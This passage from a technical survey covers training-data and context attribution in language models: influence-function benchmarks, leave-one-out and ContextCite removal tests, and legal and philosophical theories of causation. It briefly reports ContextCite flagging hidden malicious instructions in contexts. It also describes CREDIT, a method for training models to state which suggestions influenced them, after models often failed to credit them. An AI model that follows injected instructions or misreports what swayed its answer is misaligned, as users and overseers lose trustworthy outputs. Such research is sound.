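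The linear datamodeling score, used in the evaluation of *LoRIF*, tests whether the estimates predict the results of retraining on random subsets. It is the rank correlation, across subsets, between the summed scores of the documents in each subset and the output of the model retrained on that subset. A score of 1 means that the sums put the retrained models in exactly the right order. Methods do well on this test when their scores add up correctly over large, arbitrary groups of documents. The test is less informative about whether the top-ranked document matters, because each sum includes thousands of others. Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) point out in *DATE-LM* that the test still takes hundreds of training runs, which rules it out for large models.

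Fact tracing tests whether a method ranks the documents that state a fact above other documents. Researchers often plant invented facts for this test, as Yu and colleagues did. A method can score well by finding documents that support an answer, even if removing them would not change the answer.

The third check is to remove the top-ranked documents together, retrain, and compare the change in the model's behaviour with the change from removing random documents. A method scores well if it finds a group with a large joint effect, even if no document in the group states the answer.

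A method can do well on one of these and badly on another. Suppose 20 documents state Curie's birthplace and thousands of others contain sentences like "X was born in Y". A method that ranks the 20 first would score perfectly on fact tracing, and one that ranks the others first would fail. But removing those sentences might damage the answer as much as removing the 20 documents, by making the model worse at questions about birthplaces in general.

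Heo and colleagues evaluated attribution methods on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, using the linear datamodeling score and removal tests. EK-FAC did best among the methods that can scale to models with billions of parameters. Retraining larger models was not feasible, so for those they measured how closely other methods matched EK-FAC's rankings. This is a reasonable way to compare methods of compressing gradients, but it cannot reveal errors in EK-FAC.

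### Can the estimates find the source of a fact?

The standard baseline for fact tracing, BM25, has been hard to beat. It is a simple text-search formula that scores a document by how many of the question's words it contains, with more credit for rare words. Sindlinger and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which BM25 was better at finding documents that stated a fact, one comparing it with TrackStar and the other with TracIn.

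Jiao and colleagues suspected that those tests favoured word matching, because the documents and questions shared the same names. In DATE-LM, their benchmark, they replaced names in the supporting documents with related but incorrect ones, such as Google for Microsoft. Models trained on the altered documents learned a false fact, and the researchers checked how well each method found its source. This table shows the average share of supporting documents that appeared in the top 50:

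| Method | Pythia 1B | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.305 | 0.236 | 0.313 |
| Similarity of internal states | 0.376 | 0.552 | 0.625 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.466 | 0.465 | 0.226 |
| Gradient cosine similarity | 0.493 | 0.584 | 0.626 |
| EK-FAC | 0.465 | 0.485 | not run |

Gradient methods clearly beat BM25 here, except for the dot product on the largest model. But on that model, the best gradient method was no better than comparing the model's internal states as it reads each text.

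Another DATE-LM task was to find a few toxic examples among 10,000 ordinary ones. LESS, a gradient method that adjusts for the optimizer, scored 0.627 on Llama 3.1 8B, on a scale where 1 is perfect. When the researchers added examples of toxic requests being safely refused, its score fell to 0.372, because it flagged many of the refusals. A dedicated safety classifier's score fell only from 0.782 to 0.766. The gradient methods seem to respond strongly to a text's style and subject, even when its message is the opposite.

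In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) tested this weakness for facts. They wrote 3,537 encyclopedia articles about invented subjects with the help of language models, and trained nine models on them. They also made "anti-documents", which keep an article's subject and much of its wording but omit or change the facts needed to answer questions about it. They asked the models about the articles, sometimes in disguised forms. The best of 11 text-search methods put a correct source in its top ten 37.3% of the time on average. A ranking model trained to tell real sources from anti-documents did so 52.2% of the time. The training data also included paraphrases of each article, and finding any one of them counted as a success. The results therefore show how often a method finds a document that supports the answer, and the researchers treat causal influence as a separate question.

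Sindlinger and colleagues came closer to combining the two. For each fact, they removed every sentence that mentioned both of its entities, such as Warsaw and Poland, along with many sentences that mentioned only the rarer one. They kept only the facts that the model trained on all the data could recall but the model trained without these sentences could not. This left 261 facts from Wikipedia and 52 from a collection of openly licensed text. They then checked whether influence functions ranked the sentences with both entities highest.

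On Wikipedia, at most 26% of the top ten sentences were hits, and on the other collection at most 35% were. Two thirds of K-FAC's top ten on Wikipedia mentioned only one of the two entities. These sentences may still have influenced the answer, since a model may be more likely to answer "Paris" partly because it has seen the word often. Because a hit had to mention both entities, some of the sentences counted as misses may also have been among those that the researchers removed to make the model forget the fact.

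Results for grammar varied more. For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86% of the top ten had the right construction. For reflexives such as "The boy hurt himself", the best result with the largest model was 30%, while BM25 scored 100%, presumably because it only had to find the word "himself".

The two evaluations disagree about whether correcting for curvature helps. In DATE-LM, gradient cosine similarity found more sources than EK-FAC, but Sindlinger and colleagues found that gradient similarity was consistently worse than K-FAC and TrackStar. The most likely explanation is that the evaluations scaled gradients differently. Sindlinger and colleagues scaled all the gradients to unit length, so their comparison isolates the curvature correction. DATE-LM scaled the gradients for cosine similarity but not for EK-FAC, so its comparison combines the effects of scaling and curvature.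 Its unscaled dot product, which doesn't correct for curvature, scored nearly the same as EK-FAC on both 1B models, which suggests that scaling mattered more than curvature there. The models also differed, since Sindlinger and colleagues trained theirs from scratch.

### Does removing the top-ranked text change the model?

Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, used EK-FAC to study how models learn a grammatical rule from sentences that do not directly show it. They trained five models of about 67 million parameters on 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences. For each of 15 grammatical phenomena, they set aside the sentences that showed it directly and selected the 60,000 most influential of the rest, about 2.5% of the data. They removed these 60,000 and retrained from the same starting parameters with the same data order. They then measured how often the new model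 preferred a grammatical sentence to a nearly identical ungrammatical one.

Removing the influential sentences reduced accuracy more than removing random sentences of similar length and word frequency, for all 15 phenomena and all five models. The extra drop ranged from 3 to 44 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing sentences chosen by BM25 lowered accuracy less than removing the influential ones. Removing the sentences selected for one phenomenon lowered accuracy on that phenomenon by a median of 11.4 points, but by only 0.3 points on the others. These results are good evidence that the sentences selected by score mattered as groups, but they don't test the score of any single sentence.

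Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, got much weaker results from a similar removal. They fine-tuned four models of 1 to 7 billion parameters to follow instructions. They then used EK-FAC to rank the training examples by how much each should raise or lower the models' chance of declining an unanswerable question, and selected 2.5% of the examples from each end of the ranking. Deleting these examples or doubling their weight had small and unstable effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Trying other weights did not help.

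Luo and colleagues then kept the same instructions but rewrote the responses. Replacing them with refusals consistently made the models decline more often, and replacing them with answers made them decline less often. Both effects were much larger than those of rewriting random examples, so the scores did identify examples where changing the data made an unusually large difference. But rewriting gives the model a new response to learn from, which deletion does not, so these results do not confirm the influence function's prediction about deletion.

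Two differences may explain why deletion worked for Dai and colleagues but not for Luo and colleagues. First, Dai and colleagues trained from scratch, so the deleted sentences were a substantial part of the model's training data. Luo and colleagues started from models already trained on a vast amount of text, and those models could probably decline questions to some extent without the deleted examples. Second, Dai and colleagues tested preferences between pairs of sentences, which is close to what their scores estimated, whereas Luo and colleagues estimated effects on the probability of particular refusals but then counted how often the models actually refused.

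But training from scratch cannot be the whole explanation. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Coalson and colleagues trained a model of 160 million parameters on a billion tokens of web text and used EK-FAC to find documents that made it toxic. Dropping the top-ranked 10% of documents reduced toxicity by 10% at most. Dropping half of all documents reduced it by 33%, but made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. Coalson and colleagues reduced toxicity four- to tenfold by penalizing small clusters of influential tokens during training and leaving the rest of each document alone. A web page can contain a few toxic words among hundreds of harmless ones, so its total score may poorly predict the effect of deleting the whole page. Dai and colleagues scored single sentences, which may be another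 reason their deletions worked. No experiment has yet varied these differences one at a time, so it is unclear which matters most.

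## Removing a retrieved document from the prompt

A retrieved document is much easier to remove than a training document, because only the prompt changes. Nobody has to train a second model, so there are no differences between training runs to average out. Apart from rounding errors, the model always assigns a fixed answer the same probability for the same prompt. One comparison is therefore enough to measure the effect on that answer, whereas the earlier example of a training document needed about 200 pairs of runs.

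The leave-one-out test on a prompt has four steps:

1. Give the model the question with all the retrieved documents and record its answer.
2. Delete one document and leave the rest of the prompt as it was.
3. Either rescore the original answer under the shorter prompt or have the model write a new one.
4. Put the document back and repeat with the next one.

With rescoring, m documents take m + 1 runs, as *Jevidence* (2026) notes: one with the full prompt and one for each deletion.

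### Rescoring and regenerating

To rescore an answer, the researcher gives the model the shortened prompt followed by the original answer, and records the probability of each answer token given everything before it. The logarithms of these probabilities add up to the log-probability of the whole answer, and the document's effect is the drop in this total from its value under the full prompt. Randl, Rocchietti and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations*, fix the original tokens this way to compare the same output across different sets of documents. Rescoring is fast because the model can process all the answer's tokens at once, but it does not show what the model would have written without the document.

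Rescoring can also miss a document's effect on the later parts of an answer. Suppose a model is given a biography of Marie Curie and writes "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw. Warsaw was then part of the Russian Empire." If a researcher deletes the biography and rescores only the second sentence, "Warsaw" may remain very likely because the first sentence is still in the model's input.

Regenerating the answer without the document shows what a user would have seen, and it works with models that return only text. The result depends on how the researcher compares the two answers. If the model samples its tokens at random, the new answer may also differ for reasons unrelated to the deletion, so the researcher needs to generate several answers.

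*Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2024) compares scores based on log-probability with scores based on the similarity of regenerated texts, using summaries and question answering. The two kinds of score ranked the parts of the input differently. The log-probability scores still did well when evaluated by text similarity, so the researchers recommend using log-probability when it is available. They also surveyed 88 machine-learning practitioners, more of whom thought that a text-similarity measure gave the more faithful explanations. This may only mean that those explanations looked more plausible, since the participants could not see how the model had produced its summaries.

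### What else a deletion changes

Deleting the first of five documents also shortens the prompt and moves the other four forward. *Challenges and Opportunities in Text Generation Explainability* (2024) warns that the effects of such changes are hard to separate from the effect of losing the content.

These effects can be large for individual questions. In *Stable-RAG*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct the same five passages in different orders. Even when the passage with the correct answer stayed in first place, reordering the others led to a hallucinated answer for 50.8% of 1,000 questions. With that passage in fourth place, the figure was 85.5%. Both figures come from trying many orders, so they overstate the typical effect of one deletion. Randomly shuffling the passages lowered the accuracy of a fine-tuned version of the model by only 2 to 6 percentage points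 on three datasets.

Randl and colleagues found little sign of a position effect. When they gave three models of 7 to 12 billion parameters ten short passages in random order, the attributions followed the passages' content rather than their place in the prompt. Both results could be right, because the order can change the answer to a particular question without consistently favouring any position.

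Replacing the deleted text with a placeholder can keep the other documents in place, although the placeholder may itself affect the answer. Another method leaves the document in the prompt but hides it from the model's attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on other tokens. *Jevidence* hides the tokens from every layer. In *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) reduce the attention to a token gradually, and note that researchers have not agreed on how to do this. Unlike deleting a document, which only requires editing the prompt, hiding tokens requires access to the model's internals.

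### ContextCite

One run per document is affordable for five documents but not for hundreds of sentences. In *ContextCite* (2024), Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues reduced the number of runs by applying the idea behind datamodels to the prompt. Their method has five steps:

1. Split the context into sources. They mostly used sentences, but a source can also be a word or a whole document.
2. Draw random subsets of the sources, keeping each source with probability ½, and delete the rest.
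3. Rescore the original answer under each subset to get its probability p, then convert p to log-odds, log[p/(1 − p)].
4. Fit a linear equation that predicts the log-odds from which sources were present, using LASSO so that most weights are exactly zero.
5. Use each source's weight as its attribution score.

The method uses log-odds because a sum of weights can exceed 1, the maximum for a probability. The exact wording of a long answer always has a very low probability, so its log-odds are almost identical to its log-probability.

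Suppose a search returns three passages for the question about Curie's birthplace: the biography, the travel guide that mentions a Marie Curie museum in Warsaw, and an article on radium that mentions neither Curie nor Warsaw. ContextCite would choose the subsets at random, but these four make the arithmetic easy:

| Passages in the prompt | Probability of "Warsaw" | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Biography | 0.88 | 1.99 |
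| Travel guide | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Radium article | 0.25 | −1.10 |
| All three | 0.95 | 2.94 |

For these subsets, a passage's weight before the LASSO penalty is the average log-odds with the passage minus the average without it. The biography's weight is (1.99 + 2.94)/2 − (0.00 − 1.10)/2, or about 3.02. The travel guide's is 1.03, and the radium article's is −0.07. A penalty that moves every weight 0.20 toward zero leaves 2.82 for the biography, 0.83 for the guide and exactly zero for the radium article.

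The equation also makes predictions for subsets the model was not run on. After LASSO, its constant term is −0.86, so without the biography it predicts log-odds of −0.86 + 0.83 = −0.03, or a probability of about 0.49. A leave-one-out test would measure this probability directly. With three passages, that test takes four runs, the same number as ContextCite, but ContextCite needs fewer runs when the context is longer. For example, Cohen-Wang and colleagues used 32 subsets to attribute an answer about the weather in Antarctica to a context of 98 sentences.

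This works well if few sources matter and their effects on the log-odds add up. Liaw and colleagues point out that methods of this kind have no accuracy guarantee and can fail when parts of the context interact. Suppose one passage names a film's director, another gives that director's birthplace, and the model needs both to answer where the film's director was born. If a correct answer scores 1 and any other answer scores 0, each passage has a leave-one-out effect of 1. A linear equation fitted to the scores for all four subsets of the passages gives each passage a weight of 0.5, which correctly predicts the effect of removing both but only half the effect of removing one.

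### How well ContextCite predicts removals

In 2024, Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, using up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets, two of questions about Wikipedia articles and one of news articles to summarize. They measured how far the answer's log-probability fell when they removed the one, three or five highest-scoring sentences. They also computed the linear datamodeling score, using random subsets of the context instead of retrained models. With 32 subsets, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out scores, attention weights, gradients and text similarity on both measures.

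ContextCite was also tested on contexts containing hidden malicious instructions. When an instruction changed the model's answer, ContextCite ranked it as the most influential source more than 95% of the time. This is a fairly easy case for a removal test, because the model would be unlikely to give that answer without the instruction.

Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, found that ContextCite still predicts the effects of removals well. They tested it on Llama 3 8B and two Qwen3 models with the same three datasets, and its linear datamodeling scores ranged from 0.77 to 0.97. They caution that this measure favours ContextCite, which is fitted to the same kind of random removals.

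Attribution is more difficult in long conversations. *Tokengeist* (2026) describes using ContextCite with only 64 subsets on conversations with AI agents that had a median length of 77 sentences. With more weights than measurements, LASSO sets all but a few weights to zero. The same was true of the Antarctica example, but only two of its sentences mattered much. If an agent's action depends on many earlier messages, some of those messages will probably get a score of zero.

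Randl and colleagues reported that methods that score each answer token separately did much better than ContextCite on their removal test, because ContextCite gives one score for the whole output. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) also aimed to predict the effects of removals, but used a method that learns to do so from the model's attention. *AttriBoT* (2024) made leave-one-out tests faster.

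### When the model already knows the fact

A model may have learned a fact in training that also appears in the prompt. To study this, Trinh and colleagues built 1,987 multiple-choice questions on cybersecurity, each with six passages. They fine-tuned models on the source documents for three of the passages, but not the other three, and compared attributions before and after. Scores from ContextCite and two methods based on leave-one-out generally fell after fine-tuning. The rankings also changed. Agreement between the original and fine-tuned models' rankings was only 0.34 to 0.56, where 1 means identical rankings.

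The researchers then used the scores to guess which passages came from the fine-tuning documents. The best of four methods was right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

They consider the change in scores a failure, because a passage that supports the answer should keep its score even if the model has learned the same information. That is reasonable if the goal is to find supporting evidence. If the goal is to measure whether the model needs the passage, the score should fall once the model has learned the fact. Fine-tuning may also have changed the rankings for reasons unrelated to the facts it taught.

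### Training models to report what they relied on

Removal tests can also provide training labels. Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, trained models to end each answer with a line naming the information they had relied on, or "none". They call the method CREDIT. Each question came with a piece of information that pointed to a known answer, such as a user's suggestion or a retrieved passage. To label it, they recorded the model's answer with the information present, removed the information, and had the model answer four more times:

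- The information is influential if the original answer matches the one it points to, and at most one of the four new answers does.
- It is non-influential if the original answer does not match, or if at least three of the four new answers do.
- If the original answer matches and exactly two of the new ones do, they leave the case out.

Four samples give a noisy label when the model is unsure. If the model would give the suggested answer half the time without the information, the information has a 31% chance of being labeled influential and a 31% chance of being labeled non-influential. The labels still seem mostly sound, since annotators who reviewed 100 of the trained model's errors questioned only eight of the labels.

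The training questions came from four datasets covering trivia, school science, academic subjects and common sense. The information was a user's suggestion, a retrieved passage, a tool's output or another AI's answer. Zhou and colleagues kept each model's reasoning and answer, rewrote only the final line to match the label, and fine-tuned the model on the result.

They tested the models on separate questions about trivia and common misconceptions. They report balanced accuracy, the average of two rates: how often the model credits influential information and how often it correctly leaves out non-influential information. A model that always or never gives credit scores 0.50. These are the results for user suggestions:

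| Model | Balanced accuracy before | After | Influential suggestions not credited, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.49 | 0.86 | 100% | 14% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.80 | 0.90 | 19% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.60 | 0.87 | 66% | 7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.62 | 0.85 | 56% | 19% |

Qwen3-8B stayed at 0.50 when the researchers shuffled the labels among examples, so the improvement came from the labels and not from learning to write the extra line. It also stayed at 0.50 when they trained it to acknowledge the suggestion only in its reasoning.

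The task was easier than these scores suggest. A rule that credits the suggestion whenever the answer agrees with it would score between 0.76 and 0.89, because models rarely give a suggested wrong answer unless the suggestion influenced them. A better test includes only answers that agree with the suggestion, where this rule is no better than chance. Qwen3-8B rose from 0.49 to 0.77 on this test, Qwen3-14B from 0.68 to 0.82 and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B from 0.64 to 0.74. These gains are smaller, but they show that the models learned more than checking for agreement.

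The gain on retrieved text was also more modest. On science questions with passages that argued for a false answer, Qwen3-8B's balanced accuracy rose from 0.66 to between 0.77 and 0.84, depending on the training run. The variety of the training data also mattered, since Qwen3-8B's score on tool outputs fell from 0.72 to 0.53 when the researchers trained it on user suggestions alone.

Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that information can reinforce an answer without changing it, but their definition counts such information as non-influential. If a model would have answered "Warsaw" anyway, CREDIT trains it to write "none" even if the biography made it more confident. "None" therefore means that the model would probably have given the same answer without the information, not that it didn't use the information. The definition also excludes information that changes the answer to something other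 than what the information suggests, as when a wrong suggestion prompts the model to correct it.

### Dependence and the internal route

Even a perfect removal test measures only how the output depends on a document, and the same dependence can have different causes inside the model. In the ContextCite example, the travel guide made "Warsaw" more likely without stating Curie's birthplace. The model may have inferred the birthplace from the museum's location, or the guide may have triggered recall of something the model learned in training. Deleting the guide would lower the probability of "Warsaw" in both cases.

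A small effect is just as ambiguous. Abbas and colleagues used false values in the retrieved passages to label claims as coming from the passages or from the model's memory, then tested whether removal scores could recover those labels. Leave-one-out scores reached only 0.54 to 0.67 across six models, where 0.5 is chance. ContextCite, which they tested on one model, scored 0.51, indistinguishable from chance.

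They think this is because deleting a passage does not create a conflict between two values, so a passage the model used can still score low if another source gives the same value. Replacing the value does create a conflict, but a model could use a passage and still not output a false value placed in it. To find how the model reached its answer, researchers have to examine its internal computations, as van Dort and Heuss did for citations.

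## Why a copy can hide a document's influence

Suppose a prompt contains the Curie biography and a word-for-word reprint of it, and the model cannot name her birthplace from memory. It answers "Warsaw" if at least one of the two texts is there and gets the answer wrong otherwise. With 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the scores are:

| Texts in the prompt | Score |
|---|---|
| Both | 1 |
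| Biography only | 1 |
| Reprint only | 1 |
| Neither | 0 |

The biography has a leave-one-out effect of 1 − 1 = 0, and so does the reprint. Removing both has an effect of 1 − 0 = 1. If we remove the biography first and then the reprint, the first removal has no effect and the second has an effect of 1. The leave-one-out test misses this effect because it puts each text back before removing the next.

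For any two documents A and B, the effect of removing both, minus the sum of the two single effects, is

v(A alone) + v(B alone) − v(both) − v(neither).

In this example it is 1 + 1 − 1 − 0 = 1, so removing one document at a time reveals none of the joint effect. In general, it is zero when the effects of the two documents add, and positive when either document can partly replace the other.

### Each extra copy counts for less

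Copies often improve an answer gradually. Suppose each copy of a fact has an independent 50% chance of being enough for the model to get the answer right. With k copies, the chance of a correct answer is then 1 − 0.5ᵏ:

| Copies | Chance of a correct answer | Effect of removing one | Sum of the single effects | Effect of removing all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
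| 4 | 0.9375 | 0.0625 | 0.25 | 0.9375 |
| 8 | 0.996 | 0.004 | 0.031 | 0.996 |

With four copies, removing one lowers the chance from 0.9375 to 0.875, a loss of 0.0625. The losses from removing each copy alone add up to only 0.25, about a quarter of the loss from removing all four.

Each extra copy of a document halves the effect of removing one copy, while the effect of removing them all keeps growing. A ranking by leave-one-out effect would therefore put a fact that appears in one obscure document above a fact that appears in eight, even though the eight documents together improve the model's reliability far more than the single document does.

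The loss looks larger on some scales, such as log-odds. Suppose the chances in the table are the probabilities that the model assigns to the right answer. Going from four copies to three then lowers the odds from 15:1 to 7:1, and the log-odds fall by 0.76. Going from ten copies to nine lowers the probability by only 0.001, but the log-odds still fall by 0.69. They fall only because every copy in this example makes a wrong answer less likely. If a reprint adds nothing once the model has the biography, removing the reprint changes neither the probability nor the log-odds.

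### Random subsets do not solve the problem

Random subsets give a copied document some credit, as the earlier table for training data showed, but very little if it has many copies.

ContextCite includes each source with probability one half. If five sources are interchangeable copies, any one of which is enough for a correct answer, a copy makes a difference only when the other four are absent. This has a probability of 0.5⁴, or 0.0625, so the estimated effect of each copy is 0.0625. The five effects add up to 0.31, although removing all five copies has an effect of 1.

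These figures are for an unlimited number of subsets. With 32 subsets, the number used in the earlier ContextCite example, only one on average lacks all five copies. There is a 36% chance, (31/32)³², that every subset contains at least one copy. The model then answers correctly every time, and all five copies get a score of exactly zero.

Giving each document only a 10% chance of inclusion would raise the effect of one copy to 0.9⁴, or about 0.66, but such small subsets differ greatly from the real prompt or training set.

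### Imperfect copies and documents that need each other

A copy hides a document's influence only to the extent that it can replace the document. Suppose the biography alone gives a 0.90 chance of "Warsaw", and the history of physics, which only calls Curie a native of the Polish capital, gives 0.60 alone. Together they give 0.96. Removing the biography lowers the chance by 0.36, while removing the history lowers it by 0.06. The history therefore hides part of the biography's influence, and the biography hides nearly all of the history's.

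A copy can also replace a document for one question but not another. The biography gives Curie's year of birth and the history does not, so deleting the biography may leave the answer "Warsaw" unchanged but remove the answer "1867". A restatement can preserve a fact but not the wording, so it should hide less of a document's influence when influence is measured by how well the model predicts the document's own sentences.

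Some documents work only together. In the earlier film director example, the model needs both the passage with the name and the one with the birthplace, so removing either one has an effect of 1, and so does removing both. The single effects add up to 2, and the formula above gives 0 + 0 − 1 − 0 = −1. Each passage is necessary, but their individual effects cannot be separate shares of one correct answer.

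If there is also a reprint of the passage that gives the birthplace, removing the passage that names the director still has an effect of 1, but removing either copy of the birthplace passage alone has an effect of 0. The model needs both facts equally, but a leave-one-out ranking attributes the answer entirely to the director passage because only the birthplace passage has a copy.

### The but-for test and where it fails

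When the outcome is simply right or wrong, the leave-one-out test is what lawyers call the but-for test, under which an act caused an injury if the injury would not have happened without the act. *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern, 2008) describes it as perhaps the most widely used test of causation in cases about civil wrongs. *Causes and Explanations* (Halpern and Pearl) traces the idea to David Hume, who wrote of a cause in 1748 that "if the first object had not been, the second never had existed".

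The counterfactual test fails in two well-known situations, one of which is overdetermination. In an example from Halpern and Pearl, two arsonists drop lit matches in a dry forest, and either match alone would have burned it down. The forest would still have burned if either match had been missing, so neither passes the test.

The other is preemption, in which one cause produces the effect before a backup cause can. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock shatters it a moment before Billy's would have. Most people would say that Suzy broke the bottle and Billy did not, but the but-for test does not count her throw as a cause, because the bottle would have broken without it. Woydt, Kersting and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* that counterfactual explanations of machine-learning models use but-for reasoning and therefore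 miss both kinds of case.

The model may combine information from the biography and its reprint, or it may use the reprint only when the biography is missing. Deleting texts cannot show which. Halpern and Pearl point out that telling which of two candidate causes was responsible requires a fact that would differ between the two cases. In a shooting with two gunmen, that fact might be the side on which the bullet entered. For two texts in a prompt, it would have to be something inside the model.

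Preemption is easier to see in the search step. Suppose a search system ranks the biography first and the history of physics second, and puts only the top-ranked passage in the prompt. If a researcher deletes the biography from the search index, the system returns the history instead and the model still answers "Warsaw". The effect is zero, although the history was not in the original prompt.

### Lewis's chains of dependence

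In 1973, the philosopher David Lewis proposed a way to handle some cases of preemption. As Halpern and Pearl summarize it, one event causes another if a chain of events connects them and each event in the chain depends counterfactually on the one before.

This works for the search example. The biography was in the prompt because it was in the index. The model answered correctly because the biography was in the prompt. Deleting it from the prompt after the search had finished would have left the model with nothing to answer from. The biography is therefore a cause of the answer, even though the answer does not depend directly on its presence in the index.

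Tracing a chain of dependence does not help when the biography and the reprint are both in the prompt and the model uses both. Any step from the biography to the answer has a parallel step from the reprint, so the answer depends on neither. As under the but-for test, neither text counts as a cause. According to Halpern and Pearl, chains also fail in the bottle example, because once Billy has thrown, the bottle will break even if Suzy's rock somehow misses.

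Chains can also lead to causes that seem wrong. In another of Halpern and Pearl's examples, a patient with a nonfatal illness gets a dose of medicine on Monday, so the doctor does not give another on Tuesday. Two doses would have killed the patient. The Monday dose prevented the Tuesday dose, and the absence of a Tuesday dose kept the patient alive, so by Lewis's rule the Monday dose saved the patient's life, even though the patient would have lived without it.

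### Wright's NESS test

In law, Richard Wright proposed a different solution in 1985, the NESS test, under which a cause is a necessary element of a sufficient set. *The Utility of the NESS Test of Factual Causation in Scots Law* explains that Wright built on a largely identical test by H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré and on work by the philosopher J. L. Mackie. In *Causation and the Law*, Fumerton and Kress (2001) called Wright's analysis the most successful and influential recent work in the area.

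To apply the test to a document d, look for a set S of documents that were actually present such that

v(S) = 1 and v(S without d) = 0.

For the biography, S can be the biography alone. The model answers correctly with it and has nothing to answer from without it. The reprint passes the same test, so both are causes. This agrees with a common intuition about overdetermination. Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025), in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, give the example of someone who spends time in sunny Rome and also visits a tanning salon. Either would have produced the tan, and they want their account to treat both as causes.

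The NESS test leaves open what "sufficient" means. Halpern illustrates this with a case from Wright. Paula poisons Victoria's tea, Victoria drinks it, and Sharon shoots Victoria dead before the poison takes effect. The poison and the drinking together seem sufficient for death, and the drinking alone does not, so the poison seems to pass as a cause. Wright replied that the poison would be a cause only if Victoria was still alive when it took effect. Halpern objected that the poison and the drinking are sufficient even without that condition, because Victoria dies whether or not she is alive at that moment. *Once More into the Bramble Bush* defends the test against such criticisms by distinguishing causal sufficiency from merely analytical or empirical sufficiency.

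Halpern's own repair requires a set to stay sufficient when we add any other facts that were true at the time. If Victoria did not die when the poison would have killed her, adding that fact rules out the poison as a cause.

The search example needs the same repair. Once we add the fact that the history was not in the prompt, its presence in the index no longer guarantees the answer, and only the biography remains a cause. Without that fact, the history's presence in the index seems sufficient for the answer, since the system would have found it if necessary.

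Even with this repair, the test only labels each page a cause or not a cause. If a thousand pages state Curie's birthplace and any one is enough, the test labels all thousand as causes and does not distinguish them from a page that is the only source of a fact.

### Halpern and Pearl's definitions

Halpern and Pearl keep the idea of counterfactual dependence but test for it in a changed situation. Their definition has three conditions, which for a document come to roughly this:

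1. The document was present and the model gave the answer.
2. There is some way of setting other facts, such as which other documents are present, under which removing the document changes the answer. With the document present, these settings must leave the answer unchanged, even if one restores any of the steps between the document and the answer to what actually happened.
3. The cause includes nothing superfluous.

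Under the second condition, the biography is a cause because the answer depends on it once the reprint is deleted. The reprint is a cause for the same reason. In the search example, the biography is a cause but the history is not. Deleting the biography from the index makes the answer depend on the history, but the history was not in the original prompt, and keeping it out makes the answer disappear.

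This verdict depends on a situation that did not happen, and considering such situations can make too many things count as causes. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) discusses a bodyguard who puts an antidote in coffee that nobody has poisoned. The antidote counts as a cause of survival because it would have mattered if the coffee had been poisoned. Similarly, a web page that corrects a false claim about Curie's birthplace could count as a cause of the answer "Warsaw" even if no other document made the false claim.

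Halpern's 2015 definition therefore lets one hold other facts fixed only at their actual values, so one can no longer delete the reprint to test the biography. The two texts together are now the cause, and each alone is only "part of a cause". This is close to what removal experiments measure, because the cause is the smallest group whose removal changes the answer. The drawback is that no single copy is ever a cause by itself, so with a thousand interchangeable copies, the only cause is all thousand together.

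Holding facts fixed still gives the right result for the search example. If the history stays out of the prompt, removing the biography from the index removes the answer, so the biography is a cause. A researcher can keep the history out by deleting the biography's passage from the prompt without running the search again. Deleting the biography from the index and searching again instead tests whether the whole system needed it.

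The verdict also depends on which facts the analyst describes. Halpern gives the example of a forest fire that either lightning or a dropped match would have been enough to start. In the simplest description, only the two together are a cause. If the analyst adds variables for whether the fire started from lightning alone, the match alone or both, the lightning and the match each become a full cause. Halpern considers this a feature, because someone who includes these variables presumably cares how the fire started. It is more of a problem for language models, because an analyst could make the biography a cause by adding a variable for "the answer came from both texts", and removal tests could not show whether that variable describes anything real in the model.

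Unequal contributions produce stranger results. In another of Halpern's examples, company A dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river, company B dumps 60, and the fish die. Suppose instead that publisher A prints a fact 100 times and publisher B prints it 60 times, and that the model learns the fact only after seeing it a certain number of times. Under the 2015 definition:

- If the model needs 120 repetitions, each publisher is a cause.
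- If it needs 80, only A is a cause, and B is not even part of one.
- If it needs 50, neither is a cause alone, but the two together are.

B repeats the fact 60 times in all three cases. Under the earlier definition, B's status at a threshold of 80 would depend on whether A could have printed the fact between 21 and 79 times, which seems an odd basis for B's credit.

A cause in this sense can also differ from a good explanation. Halpern (2024) notes in *Mathematical Explanations* that when either of two events is enough, only the pair is a cause, but each event alone can explain the outcome to someone who does not already know about that event. When both events are needed, each is a cause, but only the pair explains the outcome to someone who knows of neither. The biography may therefore be a good explanation for a reader who wonders why a model answered "Warsaw", even if it was not necessary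 for that answer.

### Degrees of responsibility

*Responsibility and Blame*, by Chockler and Halpern, assigns each cause a degree of responsibility instead of a yes-or-no verdict. The degree is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other facts that must change before the outcome depends on that cause. In an election won 6–5, each winning voter has a responsibility of 1, because changing that one vote would reverse the result. In an election won 11–0, five other voters must switch before any one vote becomes decisive, so each voter has a responsibility of 1/6.

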